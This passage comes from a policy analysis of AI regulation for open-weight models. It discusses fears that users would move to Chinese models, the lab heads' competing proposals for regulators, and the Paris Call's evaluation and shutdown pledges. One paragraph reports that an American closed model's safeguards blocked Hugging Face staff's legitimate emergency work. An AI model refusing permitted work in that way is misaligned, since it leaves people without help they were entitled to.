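Gomez has interests too. Canada's government plans to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Cohere stands to gain if customers and governments distrust its American competitors. But he doesn't oppose all rules. After the G7 meeting in June, he said of AI governance that "the consensus was we need something", SecurityWeek reports.

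Observers could test the charge once the Authority has reviewed some models. The charge would look more credible if the thresholds repeatedly fell just below rivals' models and just above the founders' own, or if rivals waited much longer for an answer. The Authority could make this easy to check by publishing how long each review took and who took part. If it refused, outsiders could reasonably become more suspicious.

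### Whether rules at home move users to Chinese models

The July letter warns that early restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". It came out while US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, and Huang opposed such a ban in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). Replit, an American coding company that signed the letter, also criticised the idea.

The debate often mixes up restricting American open models with banning Chinese ones. Restricting American models would leave Chinese ones as the best available for download, while banning Chinese models would take away ones that many American start-ups already build on. A company could sensibly oppose both policies, but evidence against one isn't automatically evidence against the other.

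Chinese models lead American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. They gained that lead while the US had no mandatory review of open weights, so such a review can't have caused it. Price and performance are more likely reasons. The download figures show that users have alternatives if American models get worse or arrive later, but not how many would switch because of a month's testing.

Hugging Face is again the clearest example of a switch. In an emergency, its staff first tried an American closed model, then turned to a Chinese open model when the American developer's safeguards blocked their work. No law required the switch, but it suggests that users will change models quickly when an American one refuses legitimate work, and that they may worry less than politicians do about where a model comes from.

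Comparing usage before and after a rule took effect would give better evidence. The US order that kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days in June would be a good case to study. If customers moved to Chinese open models and stayed there after 1 July, that would strongly support the letter's warning. If most of them moved to another American service or returned to Anthropic, the risk from a 30-day review is probably small.

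### The regulators that the laboratory heads want

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to take the lead. They disagree about how much of this work a government should do. Axios compares the bodies they have in mind to the Federal Aviation Administration, FINRA and the International Atomic Energy Agency. At least Anthropic and Hassabis are closer than those comparisons suggest, since Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent".

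Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens. Of the three designs, only this one could reliably stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights. A mistaken refusal would also harm open developers more than under the other two, because they could not publish anyway. They would need a quick appeal, and probably a rule that the agency may block a model only for dangers it has listed in advance. The agency would have no power abroad, so a Chinese laboratory could still publish its weights.

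Hassabis's industry-funded body would start with voluntary reviews. Open-weight developers could decline at first, which would protect them from a hostile board but also let careless ones avoid testing. Review might later become a condition of selling in the American market. That would put pressure on companies that sell a service there, but little on a developer that gives its weights away and has no American customers.

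Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Hassabis would also review models from any country, but Altman's plan would put pressure on governments as well as companies. Open weights weaken that leverage, because a government that can download a model a few months behind the frontier has less to fear from losing access to the newest one. The forum would work best if it also offered something open weights can't supply, such as early warning of attacks.

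Countries disagree about whether to support such a body. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September, 20 countries asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. An American-led forum might suit him better than a UN institution, but the United States would still have to accept common rules.

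Open developers might prefer Hassabis's plan because it starts voluntarily and offers them board seats, provided the body is the one he described. But if the choice is between an agency that answers to Congress and a private authority run by three competitors, a small open-weight company could reasonably prefer the agency, even with its power to block releases.

### The Paris call, and the promise to shut models down

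Both open and closed developers have signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text, dated 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It begins by stating that AI should be safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all". Besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, the signatories include Mistral, Hugging Face and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, which all publish or host open weights.

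Under the call, developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Evaluators are to pay particular attention to hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository, using standard formats. This would help a review body compare a new open-weight model with earlier ones without repeating every test.

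ABC Color's account doesn't say that the evaluation must happen before release. Open developers who want to keep the promise should give the experts access before publishing the weights, while the result can still affect the release.

Developers also promise to set up ways to interrupt their models, which BetaKit describes as a promise to shut systems down when things go wrong. OpenAI can shut down a model on its own servers. Mistral can shut down its own service, but not a copy on a customer's machine.

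The promise could mean three things for a company that publishes weights. It could cover only the service the company runs itself, which would be easy for Mistral. It could cover every copy of the model, which no company can guarantee. Or it could mean that a developer should not publish a model it might later have to stop, which would rule out open release of the most capable models. Mistral and Hugging Face probably would not have signed the call if they had understood the promise in this third sense.

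The narrow reading also fits another part of the text, under which, ABC Color reports, each participant takes on responsibilities according to its role. A developer would then be responsible for its own service, a host for the downloads and hosted models on its site, and a company running its own copy for that copy. Each could write down in advance who can switch off what, and how quickly. Together they could stop a large part of a model's ordinary use, but not the use of the private copies that worry reviewers most. When a review body estimates the harm from a missed flaw in an open-weight model, it should therefore give little credit to a shutdown promise.

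Signing the Paris Call was still a step forward for Mistral. In February 2025, Wildeford asked in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* where the company's voluntary safety commitments were, just after Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had issued new ones. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the call is not binding and that its signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. Without common limits, Mistral and Anthropic could submit similar models to the same experts, get similar results and still make opposite decisions about release.
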